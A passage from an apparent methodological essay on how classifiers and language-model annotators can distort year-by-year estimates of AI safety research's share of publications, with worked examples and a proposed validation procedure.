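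The size and direction of this effect are unknown because the Emerging Technology Observatory has not published the year intervals used in its rules. The effect could be close to zero if the rules only separate articles from before 2017, when the published counts begin. The Observatory could measure the effect by removing the year rules, retraining the classifier and comparing the new counts with the published ones.

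### Language models as annotators

A language model can often recognise a topic under several names, but it applies whatever definition the prompt contains. Silva and Oduro took their definition from company frameworks and research agendas, most of them from 2025, and describe it as the dominant institutional definition "at the time of writing". They then applied it to papers from as early as 2020. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much earlier research would count as safety today, but it cannot show how much people considered safety at the time. Luu and colleagues warn that labels assigned long after a text appeared may be anachronistic.

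A classifier's accuracy can depend on the age of the text, even when the model and prompt stay the same. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on texts from different years. Both were better at answering questions about more recent news, but worse at matching citations in more recent articles to the papers cited. An analyst therefore cannot assume that a model labels recent papers more accurately than old ones, or the reverse.

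A model may also treat papers published after its training differently. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) asked models to identify invented references without looking them up. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the real references in a set mostly from 2021 to 2023, and 76% in a set from 2024 and 2025. Two Claude models with later training cutoffs did about equally well on both sets, perhaps because they had seen the newer papers in training. This problem should affect topic labels less, since an abstract describes its subject and a prompt can explain new terms.

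Changes of model version may be a greater danger. Kim and colleagues ran the same two Claude models in May and September 2026, and the false-positive rates changed under the same model names:

| Model | May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 16.1% |

The researchers had accessed the models through an outside service, using names that did not specify a dated version. For both models, the change between May and September was larger than the difference they were trying to measure between older and newer papers. If an analyst labelled one year's papers in May and the next year's in September, a change like this could look like a trend.

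A classifier's overall accuracy can stay the same while individual labels change. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), Gemini classified 12 mathematics tasks before and after an update. After the update, it misclassified three tasks it had previously got right and corrected three earlier errors. Twelve tasks are too few to show how common this is. If the same happened when classifying AI research, the measured share of safety papers could stay the same overall but change for particular topics or countries.

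Providers can also update or retire models without notice, as *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) points out. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends recording the model version and the prompt. Silva and Oduro recorded their model versions, using one version of DeepSeek for screening and another for scoring. Both versions labelled papers from every year, so the switch should not create a trend by itself. If papers from 2026 were added and labelled with a newer model, that could create one.

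### The changing mix of safety topics

The topics in Silva and Oduro's collection changed a great deal between 2020 and 2025. The table shows each group's share of the confirmed safety papers, with approximate counts calculated from the shares:

| Group | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% (19 papers) | 32.5% (417 papers) |
| Robustness and defence, capability control, and threat modelling | 18% (6 papers) | 60% (770 papers) |
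| Agent foundations (theory of how ideal agents reason and choose) | 17.6% (6 papers) | 0.6% (8 papers) |

Interpretability's share of safety research fell, but the number of interpretability papers grew about 22-fold. Agent foundations' share nearly vanished, although roughly the same number of papers on it appeared in both years. There were only 34 safety papers in 2020, so moving three of them into or out of a group would change its share that year by about nine points.

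The middle row includes red-teaming, safeguards and alignment training, which grew with the spread of chatbots. If a classifier had missed every paper in this row, safety's measured share of all papers would have risen from 0.4% to 2.5%, instead of from 0.5% to 6.4%. A real classifier would probably identify some of these papers, but much of the measured growth depends on recognising newer work.

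In the conference tracker's data, by contrast, adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. The difference may arise because both projects had few early papers and the tracker covers fewer conferences. The projects may also have defined safety research differently, since Silva and Oduro excluded the robustness of narrow image models and the tracker's model may have included some of it. It is therefore unclear whether interpretability was already the main topic of safety research in 2020.

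### How falling recall can hide growth

Suppose that a classifier recognises 80% of safety papers on older topics and none on jailbreaks. Its false-positive rate is always 0.5%. In this invented example, the number of safety papers doubles because 200 papers on jailbreaks appear:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Safety papers on older topics | 200 | 200 |
| Safety papers on jailbreaks | 0 | 200 |
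| Safety papers found | 160 | 160 |
| Other papers wrongly labelled safety | 49 | 48 |
| Precision | 77% | 77% |
| Recall | 80% | 40% |
| Reported share | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| True share | 2% | 4% |

The classifier's recall falls because the mix of topics has changed, although it is no worse than before at recognising each topic. Checking only the papers it labels as safety would not reveal the fall, because precision is the same in both years.

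Correcting the result with one recall figure for both years would also hide the doubling in the share of safety papers. The classifier found 320 of the 600 safety papers across the two years, a recall of 53%. With that figure, the Rogan–Gladen correction would give a share of 3% in each year, which is the right average. With a separate recall figure for each year, it gives 2% and 4%.

### Testing a classifier year by year

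To find out whether errors have changed, an analyst needs expert labels from every year. A suitable test would have these steps:

1. Draw an equal number of papers at random from each year, sampling separately from the papers labelled safety and the rest. If a year has too few papers labelled safety, use all of them.
2. Ask experts to label the samples from one written definition, without showing them the classifier's labels or the publication dates.
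3. Calculate precision, recall and the false-positive rate for each year. Weight the results to allow for the different sampling rates, then correct each year's share with that year's figures.
4. When the model or prompt changes, relabel the old papers with the new version before adding new ones.
5. Publish one series under the original definition and another under the updated definition, each covering all years.

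Finding the missed papers takes the most work. In the jailbreak example, if experts read 500 papers from each year that the classifier did not label safety, they would expect to find about 2 missed safety papers from 2020 and 12 from 2025. This would usually be enough to show that recall had fallen, but the estimates for each year would be rough. If they also read 200 papers labelled safety from each year, each expert would need 35 hours in total per year of publication, at three minutes per paper. An analyst with a small budget could start with the first and last years.

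Pooling several years into one accuracy score requires fewer labelled texts than scoring each year separately, but it can mislead. Thomas and colleagues tested 19 open models on 12 collections of dated texts. Their predictions of the next year's score had an average error about a third smaller when they used only the latest year's score instead of the mean of all earlier years.

Holzinger and Colletti's grid is a good way to present the results. Each row is a classifier trained on papers up to a certain year, and each column is a year of test papers. For a language-model annotator, the rows could be model versions. Differences along a row would show how accuracy varies with the age of the papers, and differences down a column would show the effect of changing the model.

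*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends keeping a fixed set of texts and relabelling it whenever the model version changes, to check whether the new version needs closer study. The analyst compares agreement, measured by kappa, and the share of each label before and after the change. If kappa moves by more than, say, 0.05, the analyst should investigate or relabel the whole dataset. For safety research, the fixed set should include papers from every year, since an update could affect old and new papers differently.

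Two series are necessary because a change of definition can have a large effect. Suppose that a collection has 150 papers on the robustness of image models in 2020 and 200 in 2025, and that its other safety papers increase from 50 to 400:

| Definition | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes image-model robustness in both years | 200 | 600 | 3-fold |
| Excludes it in both years | 50 | 400 | 8-fold |
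| Includes it in 2020 but excludes it in 2025 | 200 | 400 | 2-fold |

The growth figures in the first two rows measure different things, and both are valid. The figure in the last row is an error. Thomas and colleagues avoided a similar error when they tested models on arXiv's subject categories, which have changed over the years. They restored three old category codes so that papers from every year had labels from the same system.

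No project that estimated safety's share of AI research has reported precision or recall by year. The Emerging Technology Observatory gives one set of scores for its whole validation set, and the conference tracker has no human labels. Roytburg and Miller checked papers from 2022, 2024 and 2025, but each year's papers came from a different conference, so any difference between years could be due to the conferences.

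Silva and Oduro drew their validation samples from all six years together, and a random 100 of their confirmed safety papers would include only one or two from 2020. They showed that the shares of screened and confirmed papers rose in parallel, but both stages used the same definition and similar models. If both stages missed early papers with unfamiliar vocabulary, the two shares could still rise in parallel and overstate the growth.
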